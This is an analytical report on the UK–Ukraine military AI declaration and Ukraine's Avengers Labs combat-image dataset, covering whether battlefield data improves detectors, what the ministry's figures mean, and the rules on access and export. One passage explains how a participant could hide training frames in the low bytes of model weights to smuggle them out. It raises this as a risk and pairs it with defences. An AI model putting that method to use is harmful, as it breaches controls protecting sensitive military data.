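Specialist journalists in Britain generally saw the agreement as a sign of changing relations with Ukraine. The UK Defence Journal described a shift in British support from handing over equipment towards joint development and industrial cooperation. It also accepted the government's main argument, that peacetime tests can hardly reproduce the conditions in which Ukraine gathered its data. One reader, worried about ownership, asked in the comments whether foreign buyers could get hold of the AI, and expected American companies to try to buy access to the same data.

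Lunden (2026), in *UK gets its hands on Ukraine’s Avengers AI data*, thought it logical for Ukraine to use its data to build closer relationships with other countries and perhaps earn some revenue. She explained that Ukraine has combat experience and footage that Britain lacks, while the war may have left Ukraine short of the universities and research institutes that Britain can offer. She also mentioned "chilling evidence" that armies were using battlefield AI in ever more autonomous ways, a subject most of the coverage did not raise.

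The trade site DroneXL (2026) viewed the exchange differently, listing both the pilot projects and the classified information on the SCALP missile under a heading about what Britain gives in return. The British government announced the missile decision on the same day but did not say it was in exchange for data. If DroneXL is right, Ukraine received much more than help from some universities.

On the day of the signing, Zelenskyy wrote on Telegram of an "unprecedentedly strong and friendly dialogue" with the United Kingdom, the Kyiv Independent reported. He was describing relations between the two countries as a whole.

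Members of both parliaments had discussed the wider partnership the year before. Oleksandr Zavitnevych, who chairs the defence committee of Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, met a delegation from the British Parliament's Defence Committee shortly after Ukraine ratified the hundred-year treaty. "This document is not about intentions, but about real content," he told them, according to the Rada, citing the security assistance and air defence missiles that Britain had already delivered. Zavitnevych and the House of Lords committee that found the treaty's obligations vague were both assessing the treaty, not the AI declaration, whose title describes it as a statement of intent.

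### Doubts about how much AI and the data can do

Some doubts concern how much AI matters in this war. Kateryna Bondar found in her November 2024 study for CSIS that Ukraine's military AI was in "experimental deployment" and "overwhelmingly geared toward supportive functions", which means helping people with work they would be doing anyway, such as watching video or updating maps. A sceptic can make a strong case from this that AI's effect is limited. An army holds its ground with soldiers, shells, mines and very large numbers of cheap drones, and better image recognition supplies none of them. It makes some drones hit more often and saves analysts some hours. Those gains may be well worth having without changing the course of a war, and a partner that expects five million images to transform the fighting will be disappointed.

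Bondar was describing Ukrainian military AI in general, almost two years before the declaration. She has since written about the rapid spread of AI guidance on drones, so it would be wrong to count her as a critic of the British agreement.

Another doubt is whether a detector trained on Ukrainian fields and tree lines, filmed mostly by Ukrainian drones, would work elsewhere. British troops are stationed in Estonia, where forest covers about half of the country, and they might one day fight in mountains or a desert. Their drones may carry different sensors and fly at different heights, and their opponents may use vehicles that rarely appear in Ukrainian video. A model could do very well over Donetsk and poorly in any of these places, and testing it on Ukrainian frames would not reveal the weakness.

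In discussing the British deal, DroneXL's writer said he wanted someone to benchmark the Ukrainian ministry's 70% detection figure outside a war zone, but he did not oppose the exchange. He thought Ukrainian companies had already proved the value of combat data, citing SkyFall, a drone maker that trained its interceptors on thousands of combat videos to spot a Shahed faster than a pilot can.

Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the American research organisation CNA, was more hopeful. Macaulay quoted him in a March article on the platform's opening as saying that "nothing is more varied than hundreds of years' worth of data" from the world's most active battlefield. Bendett estimated that Ukraine had gathered about 2 million hours of video, or some 228 years, by late 2024. Myronenko said the ministry picks its best samples by hand so that they cover different weather and times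 of day.

Macaulay also cited two researchers' warnings about military AI in general. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor at the University of Oxford, has called AI a "fragile technology", presumably because a system that works well in familiar conditions can fail abruptly in others. She warned of "catastrophic" repercussions if armies mishandle the chain of responsibility for autonomous attacks. Margarita Konaev of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees a growing risk of errors and of "inadvertent escalation", in which fighting spreads or intensifies without any government choosing it, as decisions about targets move closer to machines. For example, a drone could mistake a neutral country's vehicle for a Russian one and set off such an escalation before anyone had time to explain the error.

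### Objections to machines that select people

Human Rights Watch, an international organisation based in New York, opposes autonomous weapons for reasons that would still apply even if the software became very accurate. So does Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that it helped to found. Their arguments apply to autonomous weapons in any country and long predate the declaration.

The moral argument concerns weapons that attack people by matching sensor data to a pattern of shape, heat or movement. Such a weapon cannot understand that the pattern is a person, so it cannot hesitate for that reason. Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation". A human soldier may also kill without hesitating, but the campaigners think the decision to take a life should at least rest with someone who can understand what it means.

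The campaigners also cite the law of war, which protects civilians, as well as soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Recognising surrender requires understanding the scene, because a man who throws down his rifle and runs towards the enemy with his arms up looks, in a single frame, much like a man attacking. The law also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander has to judge that at the time, and the campaigners doubt that programmers can settle it beforehand.

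If the weapon kills the wrong people, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible, because the commander did not choose those victims, the programmer could not foresee the situation, and nobody can punish a machine. Both groups therefore want a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are designed to target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest. They consider control meaningful only if the person in charge understands how the weapon works and can limit where, when and against what it uses force.

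Avengers Labs is relevant to this debate because infantry is one of the classes in its dataset. A detector that draws a box round a soldier is not itself a weapon, and a pilot may use it only to see better. The campaigners' objection would apply if a drone acted on that box without a further human decision. The first British competition is for models that keep drones effective when their contact with people is limited, so it matters what the drones are allowed to do during that time.

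The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on the agreement, *Ukraine and UK Sign AI Defense Cooperation Agreement* (2026), mentions "potential future risks" from the use of military AI. AI software wrote that summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view, so the entry is little evidence that the organisation objects.

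### Russian commentary

Two Russian outlets with state funding drew attention to what Britain would gain. In the daily newspaper Izvestia, Логинова (2026) wrote in *Первый мститель* ("The First Avenger"), published the day after the signing, that the agreement opened up unique opportunities for London. Life.ru's *Британия даст 12 компаниям доступ к данным Украины для разработки ИИ-дронов* (2026) ("Britain will give 12 companies access to Ukraine's data for developing AI drones") was a plain news report on the September competition. Its headline describes Britain as granting access, but according to the Ukrainian ministry, the companies that Britain selects can get access only after Ukraine has completed its own export-control checks.

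### Where the views part

Supporters and critics disagree on four questions:

- **Does battlefield data make military AI better?** Both governments assume that it does, and that British forces will benefit as well as Ukrainian ones. Sceptics doubt the size of the gain and whether it would carry over to other places and opponents.
- **Who controls the data, and what does Ukraine get in return?** Ukrainian officials regard the data as a card to play, but they have not named a price, and a model trained on it has to leave Ukraine's secure environment to be of use.
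- **Will people still decide what is attacked?** Fedorov spoke of systems that help people decide, while Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty to guarantee human control.
- **Has the declaration led to results?** Ministers promised quick practical work in a document that binds neither country to do any.

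## Does battlefield data make military AI better?

Both governments reason that a model trained on Ukrainian battlefield images should do better in combat than one trained on whatever else a British company can find. Detection models do badly on scenes unlike those they learned from, and scenes of combat between modern armies are rare outside Ukraine. According to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), foreign governments and companies wanted the data because models need such examples to recognise how people and machines look and behave on a battlefield.

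There is good evidence that real images matter, but it is harder to show that they have to come from a war. Most of the relevant experiments compare photographs with artificial images, and a photograph of a tank may come from Donetsk, an exercise in Poland or a parade.

### How scarce combat images are

Researchers outside Ukraine have trouble finding pictures of combat. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how image classifiers fail in real-world conditions, took its Ukrainian test images from just three public videos. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) found only 303 images in a web search for seven types of vehicle under camouflage. For three of those types, it found no pictures with multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from thermal sensors as well as from the eye. Companies also lacked data for training target recognition, so in 2022 the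 British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) filmed military vehicles on Salisbury Plain.

Still, Prime Minister Svyrydenko exaggerated a little when she said, as Interfax-Ukraine reported, that Ukraine's battlefield data exists nowhere else. Soldiers on both sides post drone videos every day. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) uses 18,421 frames of military vehicles collected from Telegram, X and YouTube. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. That is about a quarter of the 2 million hours that OCHI, a Ukrainian system for collecting drone video, had gathered by late 2024, according to its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev.

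A British company could therefore get some combat footage without Avengers Labs, but it would have to label the footage itself and would probably find little thermal video. Public clips are also a skewed sample, because units tend to publish their successes. A model trained only on clips of direct hits gets many examples of tanks in the open but few of empty fields, where it must learn not to report a target. The platform's advantage is that it already has millions of labelled frames and the ministry keeps adding more.

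### Real and artificial training images

The obvious substitute for combat footage is computer-generated images. A developer can place a 3D model of a tank in a virtual landscape and render it from any angle. The software can record the tank's exact position in each image, so nobody has to draw a box around it by hand. If synthetic images worked well enough, Britain would have little need for Ukraine's data.

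In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO compared simulated and real images for training a detector to tell apart 15 types of military vehicle. They tested it on 449 real photographs and measured its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when the detector finds more of the vehicles and when fewer of its detections are wrong. A detector trained on 2,250 simulated images scored 26.6, while one trained on just 120 real photographs, eight of each vehicle, scored 62.9.

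They also tried pictures from an AI image generator that they had tuned on the same few photographs, and then combined the sources:

| Training images | Score with 8 real photographs per vehicle | Score with 24 per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and AI-generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

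Artificial images did badly alone but helped considerably when combined with real ones. Adding the simulations that scored 26.6 by themselves to the smaller set of photographs raised the score by 15 points. Adding them to the larger set raised it by only five, so artificial images help more when a developer has fewer real ones.

Thermal images gave a similar result. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) compared training on 20,000 artificial thermal scenes containing small drones with training on 100 real thermal images. They trained nine models from three families and tested them on 3,000 real images. For eight of the nine, the artificial scenes alone did no better than the real images alone. Training on the artificial scenes first and then on the real images beat the real images alone for every model. The best model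 trained this way reached 71.3 on a stricter version of the score that also rewards tightly fitting boxes.

The team looked for the reason in the images. A real drone heats unevenly, with hot motors and cooler arms, and the camera adds noise and adjusts the contrast. The artificial drones looked too smooth. By one measure of how sharply brightness changes across the target, the real drones varied more than four times as much as the artificial ones.

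In an earlier experiment cited in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025), images from the generator Stable Diffusion also trained a model less well than comparable real data, even after the experimenters modified their method. *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026) describes the best ratio of real to artificial images as an unsolved question.

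So a British developer who has only simulations should gain a lot from real frames. But the real photographs in the TNO experiment came from the web, not a battlefield, and 360 of them were enough for a score of 83, so it is reasonable to question whether anyone needs five million frames.

One reason is that the TNO test was fairly easy. Most of its photographs show vehicles close up, and Fokkinga and colleagues point out that objects of that size are easy to locate, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. From a drone, a vehicle may be a few pixels across, half under a tree and next to a burnt-out wreck of the same model. Covering those combinations would take far more examples, though how many more is hard to say. The gain from the five-millionth frame is surely tiny compared with the gain from the thousandth, especially if the later frames add little variety.

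### Fog, camouflage and decoys

A battlefield differs from a test range partly because targets are harder to see. Smoke, dust and fog reduce the contrast between a target and its background, which lowers a model's confidence in the bounding boxes it draws.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) measured this for a model that looks for drones in the sky. The researchers added fog to the test images in graded steps and scored the model at each step. The lightest fog lowered its score by 19 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of the drop in the thickest fog. By moderate fog, more than 90% of the total drop had occurred and the score was under seven. Most of the failure therefore happens in conditions a pilot might call hazy, and a developer who tests only in clear air and in thick fog would not see where the model stops working.

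Some official statements are therefore hard to evaluate. Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, has claimed that the ministry's Avengers software can detect camouflaged vehicles "even in fog, snow, or low light". The software presumably can do this some of the time in some fog, but the claim doesn't include the density of the fog or the share of vehicles found, so it could describe either a very good detector or a rather poor one.

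Camouflage is harder to study because researchers need pictures of things that someone has tried to hide. Most of the 303 web images of camouflaged vehicles are close views from the ground, in which the vehicle remains clearly visible under its branches or netting. A model could score well on them and still miss a netted howitzer from 300 metres up. Combat data has an advantage here, since Russian crews hide their vehicles from Ukrainian drones as well as they can and the drones film the result. In *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that retraining had helped with tanks hidden in forests, but it gave no scores from before and after. That comparison would be the most direct evidence available for the value of the data.

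None of these studies tests decoys. Both armies put out wooden or inflatable copies of guns and air defence systems to draw fire, and a good copy can fool human annotators. If an annotator labels a plywood howitzer "artillery", the model learns to treat such decoys as targets. Ukraine is well placed to correct these labels, because its pilots often see the target being hit, and plywood burns differently from a loaded gun. But the ministry's published list of classes does not include decoys, so it is unclear whether the ministry makes these corrections.

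### What the 70% figure means

The biggest test of the Ukrainian frames so far is the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's own detector, which processes 100,000 video streams a month. In August 2026 the ministry said the detector finds 70% of all enemy targets, by day and by night.

The 70% figure predates that announcement. In *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's account of a 2025 London conference, it referred to "enemy vehicles and equipment". In October 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, spoke of 70% accuracy in detecting "unique equipment units" and said night detection was still in development, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). By August 2026 the figure covered all targets, which include infantry and drones on the ministry's list.

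If all of these statements are right, the detector has improved a great deal, because soldiers are much smaller than tanks and targets are harder to detect in night video than in day video. But it would be an odd coincidence for the score to stay at exactly 70% while the task became much harder. The ministry may have kept an old number and described it more broadly. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, published in October 2026, still dated the figure to 2025 and applied it to equipment.

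Taken literally, "70% of all enemy targets" is a figure for recall, the share of real targets that a system finds. Recall doesn't measure precision, the share of the system's alarms that are correct. A detector that marked every object as a target would have perfect recall but would be useless for telling targets from anything else.

As an invented example, suppose a day's video contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets and the rest are civilian cars, barns, wrecks and bushes. A system with 70% recall finds 70 of the targets. If it also wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,900 objects, it raises 99 false alarms. Only 70 of its 169 alarms are then right, a precision of 41%. A second system with the same recall that wrongly marks only 0.1% of those objects raises about 10 false alarms, and its precision is 88%. The ministry could truthfully describe either system with the sentence it published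 in August.

Precision also depends on where the drone is flying. If the same system, with its 1% error rate, is used in a quiet sector where only 10 of the 10,000 objects are targets, it finds seven of them and raises about 100 false alarms. Its precision drops to under 7%, although the model has not changed. A detector that is reliable during a Russian assault could therefore produce mostly false alarms over a border area in peacetime.

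How much this matters depends on what happens after the alarm. An analyst at a screen can dismiss a mistakenly flagged barn in a second, and may gladly accept many such errors if the system also finds a tank he would have missed. If a drone has lost contact with its pilot and is looking for a target by itself, a false alarm can lead it to attack the wrong thing, with legal consequences for the people who launched it.

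The 70% figure also depends on a count of the targets in each video, which people usually make by watching it. If a vehicle is so well hidden that both the people and the detector miss it, it is left out of the count. The detector's true recall, the share of all targets it finds, is then lower than the published figure by an unknown amount.

It also matters whether the ministry counts vehicles or frames. A tank may be in view for 30 seconds, and an analyst needs the system to mark it only once, but a drone in its final dive needs its target marked in nearly every frame. Shmyhal's phrase about unique units suggests that the ministry counts vehicles, which is the easier standard to meet.

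The ministry's volume figures are even less informative about quality. NCIA's *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24*, from the NATO communications agency's December 2024 conference, repeated the claim of 12,000 pieces of equipment detected a week. That count can rise because more drones are filming or because the software mistakes more objects for military equipment.

### Results from Ukrainian companies

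Three products from the 30 or more Ukrainian companies on the platform were in combat use by late September 2026, less than seven weeks after the companies officially gained access. That is very little time to train a model from scratch, fit it to a drone and persuade a unit to fly it, so the companies probably arrived with working products and used the platform to improve or check them. RBC-Ukraine described the three as developments "tested in the system".

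The combat use of three products is encouraging, since units at war are unlikely to keep using equipment that doesn't work. But some of this success would have happened anyway, and the ministry has not named the products or published how they performed before and after their makers used the frames. About nine in ten of the companies had nothing in combat use yet, though that means very little after seven weeks.

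### Whether AI guidance makes drones hit more often

For soldiers, the useful measure is whether a drone hits its target. The most quoted estimate is from a March 2025 CSIS study, in which Kateryna Bondar put the success rate at 10 to 20% for ordinary attack drones and around 70 to 80% for those with autonomous navigation. If that is even roughly right, one or two drones with autonomous navigation can do the work of eight or nine ordinary ones, a large saving in drones and pilots.

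It was an estimate, not the result of a controlled trial. Pilots choose when to use the more expensive drone. If they keep it for clear targets in good weather, its software will seem more effective than it is, and if they keep it for the most heavily jammed places, the software will seem less effective than it is.

Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the war daily, gave a much less favourable picture. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), it concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". He said guidance worked normally on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but the small quadcopters used along the front had trouble getting within range of a target and following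 it if it moved. Their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. A January 2024 video showed a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. Both armies were putting more effort into drones controlled through fibre-optic cable.

A year and a half later, the judgement about scale looks dated, because more than 200 Ukrainian companies are working on AI-powered drones and models from the ministry's platforms are in use at the front. The institute's more modest forecast, that cheap drones without AI would remain the bulk of the force for some months, has held up better. In June 2026 the Ukrainian government was still working towards putting computer vision on every frontline drone, so many of them must have been flying without it.

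The manufacturer's specific complaints are harder to check, because nobody has published newer figures for moving targets or recognition distance. Some of them concern hardware rather than data. At 500 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view and 1,280 pixels across covers a strip 1,000 metres wide, so a tank seven metres long spans about nine pixels. More training frames may help a model recognise a tank at that size. A better lens would help more, but it would add to the cost of every drone.

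Following a target is also different from recognising one. In the simplest kind of terminal guidance the institute describes, the pilot marks a target, and the drone stores that patch of the image and keeps flying towards it. The software doesn't need to identify the patch as a tank, so five million labelled tanks are of limited use to it. They become useful when the drone loses the patch behind smoke or a tree and has to find the same vehicle again, or when it has to find a target the pilot hasn't marked. Even if Bondar's estimate is exactly right, it is therefore evidence for AI guidance in general and only indirectly for the dataset.

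### How much would carry over to British forces

The pictures show the Russian army, Britain's most likely opponent in a large war. A model that can recognise Russian tanks, Russian camouflage and Shahed drones is relevant to British troops in Estonia, even where the vegetation differs from Ukraine's. Many other armies also use the T-72 and related tanks, so the images would have some value further away.

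Liiv and colleagues found large differences even between real thermal datasets, because each camera's hardware and contrast settings change how a target looks. British drones with different thermal sensors would therefore produce images that partly differ from those used to train a Ukrainian model. The drones would also fly among British, Estonian and French vehicles, few of which appear in Ukrainian video. A model trained to recognise tanks almost entirely from Russian examples may well give a British Challenger the same label as a Russian tank.

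Part of what Britain wants has little to do with labelled objects. Livingstone reported that the British competition for access asks for technology that works fully even without satellite navigation. A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored maps or pictures, but training such a system requires knowing where each frame was taken. The ministry presumably removes that information when it anonymises its frames.

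British data could fill some of the gaps, because Britain can film its own vehicles whenever it likes and Ukraine lacks that footage. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes trials, involving about 200 Dstl scientists, that collected data for developing and checking AI models, including target recognition for the air force. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, a European Defence Fund project called STORE similarly filmed military and civilian vehicles at sites in France and Norway, partly in snow and partly in milder, rainy weather.

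Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes the laboratory's ANVIL software, which uses computer vision to help drones find and identify targets. Soldiers can retrain it themselves, and with its ground control station it can take in new targets and adjust to changed conditions within 24 hours. Three Army units are receiving it, and Dstl regards it as a building block for British drone swarms. Even if Russian forces now adapt in two or three days, as the executives told CSIS, adapting within a day would be quick enough to keep up.

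Dstl hasn't published how accurate ANVIL's models are, or how many images the soldiers need. The thermal experiment suggests why the method might work with Ukrainian data. In that experiment, training on 20,000 artificial images and then 100 of the right kind worked better than training on the 100 alone. Ukrainian frames could replace the artificial images and work much better, since they come from real cameras. Soldiers in Estonia would then add a few hundred pictures from their own drones. This is speculation, because Dstl has not said that it will use ANVIL with models from Avengers Labs, and Ukraine would have to allow British soldiers to retrain them.

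If it did work, the sceptics' worry about Estonian forests would matter much less. The Ukrainian data would only need to be a better starting point than whatever British troops would otherwise use, even if it didn't match the place where they fight.

### A test that would settle the matter

Britain and Ukraine could test fairly easily whether battlefield data improves military AI. A developer would train two copies of the same detector on the same number of images. One copy would learn from simulations and peacetime photographs, and the other from a set in which Ukrainian combat frames replace half of those images. Keeping the total constant, as the landmine researchers did, ensures that any improvement comes from the kind of images rather than the number.

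The testers would then run both copies on video that neither had been trained on. Some should come from later flights over Ukraine, in sectors that supplied no training frames. The rest should come from British drones over a training area in Estonia or Poland, and show Russian-type vehicles, allied vehicles, civilian cars and decoys, in clear air and in several densities of smoke. The testers would report recall and precision for each type of object, and false alarms per hour of video. The platform's rules seem to permit such a test, because a trained model can leave the secure environment even though the frames cannot. Dstl could run the British half of the test on images that Ukraine never had.

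Comparing hit rates requires a trial at the front. Pilots would mark a target first, then be randomly assigned a drone with the combat-trained model, one with the other model or one with no AI guidance. This would prevent them from saving the best drone for the easiest shot. The trial would not take long. If one kind of drone hit 30% of the time and another 50%, about 100 flights of each would normally be enough to detect the difference, and the Ukrainian ministry says DELTA records more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets every day.

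The governments would have a fair reason to keep the detailed scores secret, because a list of what the detector misses would show Russian crews how to hide. They could still publish the difference between the two models' scores, which would reveal very little.

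## Who controls the data, and what does Ukraine get in return?

Companies and armies want Ukraine's frames even if the gain in accuracy is modest, so the terms of access matter a great deal to Ukraine. Some are in a Ukrainian government resolution and in export-control law. The rest are in the defence ministry's licences with users, which neither government has published.

### The rules of access

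Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers adopted Resolution No. 310 on 12 March 2026. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, says the resolution set up an experimental project in which the defence ministry lets others use its software to train, adjust and test military AI models. Companies and foreign defence authorities can both take part, under different rules.

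A company sends the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine a proposal with details of its owners and managers and evidence that it qualifies, and the ministry reviews it within 30 days. The ministry listed four conditions in its August announcement. A company must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, own no business there, be under no Ukrainian or international sanctions, and have no presence in the occupied territories. These conditions would keep out a Russian front company, but they don't cover whether a company can protect confidential information, so a small firm with honest owners and a badly protected network could meet all four. The ministry may address this in the licence, which has to cover confidentiality and how the ministry will monitor compliance.

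A foreign defence authority needs a treaty with Ukraine or an agreement on access to the software. The resolution excludes Russia, states with serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering or terrorist financing, states under EU arms restrictions, and offshore zones on a Ukrainian government list.

The August declaration is not a treaty and does not mention Avengers Labs, so Britain presumably needs a separate access agreement. According to Компьютерное Обозрение, the ministry's September statement refers both to a declaration of intent and to an AI agreement that Zelenskyy and Burnham signed. These are probably the same document. If the two defence ministries have signed an access agreement, they have not published it.

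British companies probably depend on such an agreement. The companies that Asters lists as eligible include suppliers to the Ukrainian ministry's procurement service, holders of Ukrainian defence contracts and enterprises critical to Ukraine's armed forces. A British start-up that has never worked in Ukraine doesn't obviously fit any of these groups. In practice the British defence ministry picks the companies, up to 12 of them, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Their proposals must satisfy both ministries. Ukraine carries out its export-control checks after the selection, so it can still turn down a company that Britain has chosen.

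### What a licence settles

Every access agreement must state where and for how long the company may use the software, whether it pays, whether it may bring in subcontractors, who is liable for breaches and how the two sides will settle disputes. The agreement must also be non-exclusive, so no company can shut its competitors out of the platform.

Ukrainian companies pay nothing to use the ministry's intellectual property. For foreign companies, the agreement can set or waive a fee, and neither government has announced whether British companies will pay one.

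Ukraine might also charge a fee when a finished product leaves the country. Chambers and Partners' *New procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies* describes a permit fee of 20–30% of value under Resolution No. 875, which the cabinet approved in July 2026. The resolution covers military goods, dual-use goods and related technologies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026). Neither law firm connects it with Avengers Labs.

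Ownership of the trained models is even less clear. Asters' list of required terms does not include it. A platform licence normally leaves the platform with its owner, but does not by itself determine who owns what users make there. Without a special clause, a British company would therefore have a good claim to a model it designed and trained, although the Ukrainian ministry could argue that much of the model's value comes from the ministry's frames.

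Ukraine has been tightening its rules on such questions. In April the government approved a policy on intellectual property in the defence industry, and Asters advises companies to put in writing who owns the results of a project, who may use them and how the rights can be transferred. But the policy concerns technology that the state created or paid for, and a model that a British firm trains at its own expense on Ukrainian state data only partly fits that description. A separate procedure, in force since 2 July, allows the ministry to license state-owned intellectual property (Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine licensing of state owned defense IP* (2026)). It could cover the ministry's dataset and software, but would not settle who owns a new model.

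Ukraine may not need to own the models if it has the right to use them. Suppose a British company trains a good detector and sells it to the British Army, and Ukraine then wants it on 100,000 drones. If the contract gave Ukraine free use, its engineers could start installing the model at once. Otherwise, Ukraine would have to buy a model trained on its own soldiers' footage, at a price set by the seller. Asters' list does not include such a right either, though it may be worth more to Ukraine than any fee. Mykhailo Fedorov promised a "win-win" in March, according to Euromaidan Press' *AI data for autonomous drone development*, but that depends on Ukraine receiving the systems.

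### Resale to other countries

Under Resolution No. 310, AI models that participants develop in the project count as military-purpose goods, which the ministry may export with a permit from Ukraine's State Export Control Service. A trained model therefore probably needs Ukrainian permission before it goes to Britain. British law applies if a British company later wants to sell the model abroad, for example to an Asian navy. The military section of the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) covers software and technology as well as goods, so a model built for weapons would probably need a British licence.

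Ukraine would have little influence over that sale. The two governments promised in the declaration to share the partnership's outputs with allies only by mutual agreement, but the promise isn't legally binding and no company was party to it. Ukraine could protect itself better by writing a consent clause into each licence.

Even clear rules are hard to enforce. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, explains in *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* that controls can apply to a model or dataset if it was specially designed for a listed weapon or if the weapon's controlled performance requires it. General-purpose algorithms usually don't meet this test. A labelled dataset is more likely to, because the labels reflect what its makers want a model to do. Five million frames with tanks and infantry labelled, on a platform built for drones, should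 be one of the easier cases for applying controls.

The transfer is hard to detect, however, because an engineer can send a file to a colleague abroad without a customs check. SIPRI notes that authorities need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and that some companies may not realise they are exporters.

### What a trained model takes with it

Resolution No. 310 forbids any direct access that would let a user extract, copy or pass on the ministry's content. But the trained model goes back to its developer, as razomua.media's *Ukraine allows training AI on combat data* explains, and the model retains much of what makes the frames useful.

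A small model can't store many of its training images. A drone's detector might have 10 million weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, at one byte each, for a total of 10 megabytes. If it were trained on five million frames of 100 kilobytes each, or 500 gigabytes in all, it would have room for about two bytes per frame, less than it takes to store the colour of a single pixel. Nearly everything it keeps must therefore be general, such as the outline of a turret or the look of a warm engine.

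A trained model can still hold traces of individual frames. Researchers have shown that models often respond more confidently to examples from their training than to new ones, so an outsider who already has a picture can guess whether a model learned from it. Researchers have also recovered near-copies of training pictures from image generators, mainly of pictures that appeared many times in the data. Searching for the image that most strongly triggers a detector's "tank" label will usually produce a blurred mixture of tank-like shapes rather than a view of a particular road.

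A dishonest participant is a greater danger. During training, each weight usually takes up four bytes, and the last byte barely affects the result. If the company's own training program can read the frames, it can write pieces of them into those last bytes. A model with 10 million weights would have 10 megabytes of hidden storage, enough for about 100 frames, and the detector would work as well as before. An insider could do this again with every new version of the model.

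The ministry could defend itself by running its own training program and letting companies choose only the settings. It could also round off the weights before releasing a model, which would destroy anything hidden in their last bytes. Developers already round weights to fit models on drones. But cleverer ways of hiding data survive rounding, so control of the training program matters more.

Removing duplicate frames and stopping training before the model begins to memorise both help prevent accidental leaks. A stricter method, differential privacy, limits how far any one example can change the weights and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be almost the same without that example. The limit would have to apply to whole flights, because several frames from one flight may show the same trench. Differential privacy also makes a model less accurate, especially on rare objects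 such as an unusual air defence radar. The ministry has not said which of these defences it uses, but it anonymises and delays the data, which makes a leaked frame less dangerous.

Other losses don't involve the original frames. A company with a good detector can run it over the many hours of combat video on Telegram, keep the boxes it draws, and train a second model on them. The second model would usually be somewhat worse, but the company would have trained it outside the secure environment. A licence can forbid this, though the ministry would have trouble proving a breach.

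Russian soldiers can also pick up a drone that crashed without exploding. If they extract its detection model, they can test nets, paint and decoys against it until it stops recognising their vehicles. Encryption on the drone makes extraction harder, and frequent retraining limits how long the stolen copy is useful. Ukraine already runs this risk with its own companies' products at the front, and British models would add to it only if someone flew them there.

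A ban on downloads therefore protects the images much better than it protects what a model can learn from them.

### What Britain offers

The British offer is broad and contains few figures. The Prime Minister's Office promised that British universities and companies would help Ukraine solve "urgent challenges" faster, and that the data would be turned into technology with long-term benefits for both countries. The two governments also intend to develop models jointly. That would probably suit Ukraine better than having a British company develop them alone, since a joint developer has a stronger claim to the finished models.

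The hromadske article *Ukraine, UK team up to develop AI-powered military technology* also lists computing power, which might be part of the offer, but neither side has said whose computers the partners would use. Training AI models takes expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, and Russia keeps attacking Ukraine's power stations, so time on British computers would be a real contribution.

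It is hard to tell whether this is a fair exchange. The first British competition is for models that keep drones working when links to people or satellites fail, which Ukrainian units need. But the pilot closest to deployment will help Britain first, because it uses Ukrainian data to help guard a British defence site, and the press release does not mention a similar installation in Ukraine.

Ukraine would get more in return if the SCALP decision were part of the deal. Information on the missile's British parts helps Ukraine assemble a weapon that can hit targets far behind the front, and Ukrainian leaders would surely value that above a research programme. The British government mentioned the decision in the same press release as the AI deal, but only as something the deal "comes after", and the sentence beginning "In return" does not mention the missile.

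DroneXL called the missile components a "sweetener", inferring that they were a form of payment. The inference is reasonable because Ukrainian officials had openly described the data as leverage in negotiations, Yuriy Myronenko had suggested that a partner might pay in ammunition, and both announcements came on the same trip. Governments often settle several matters at once without publishing how one affected another.

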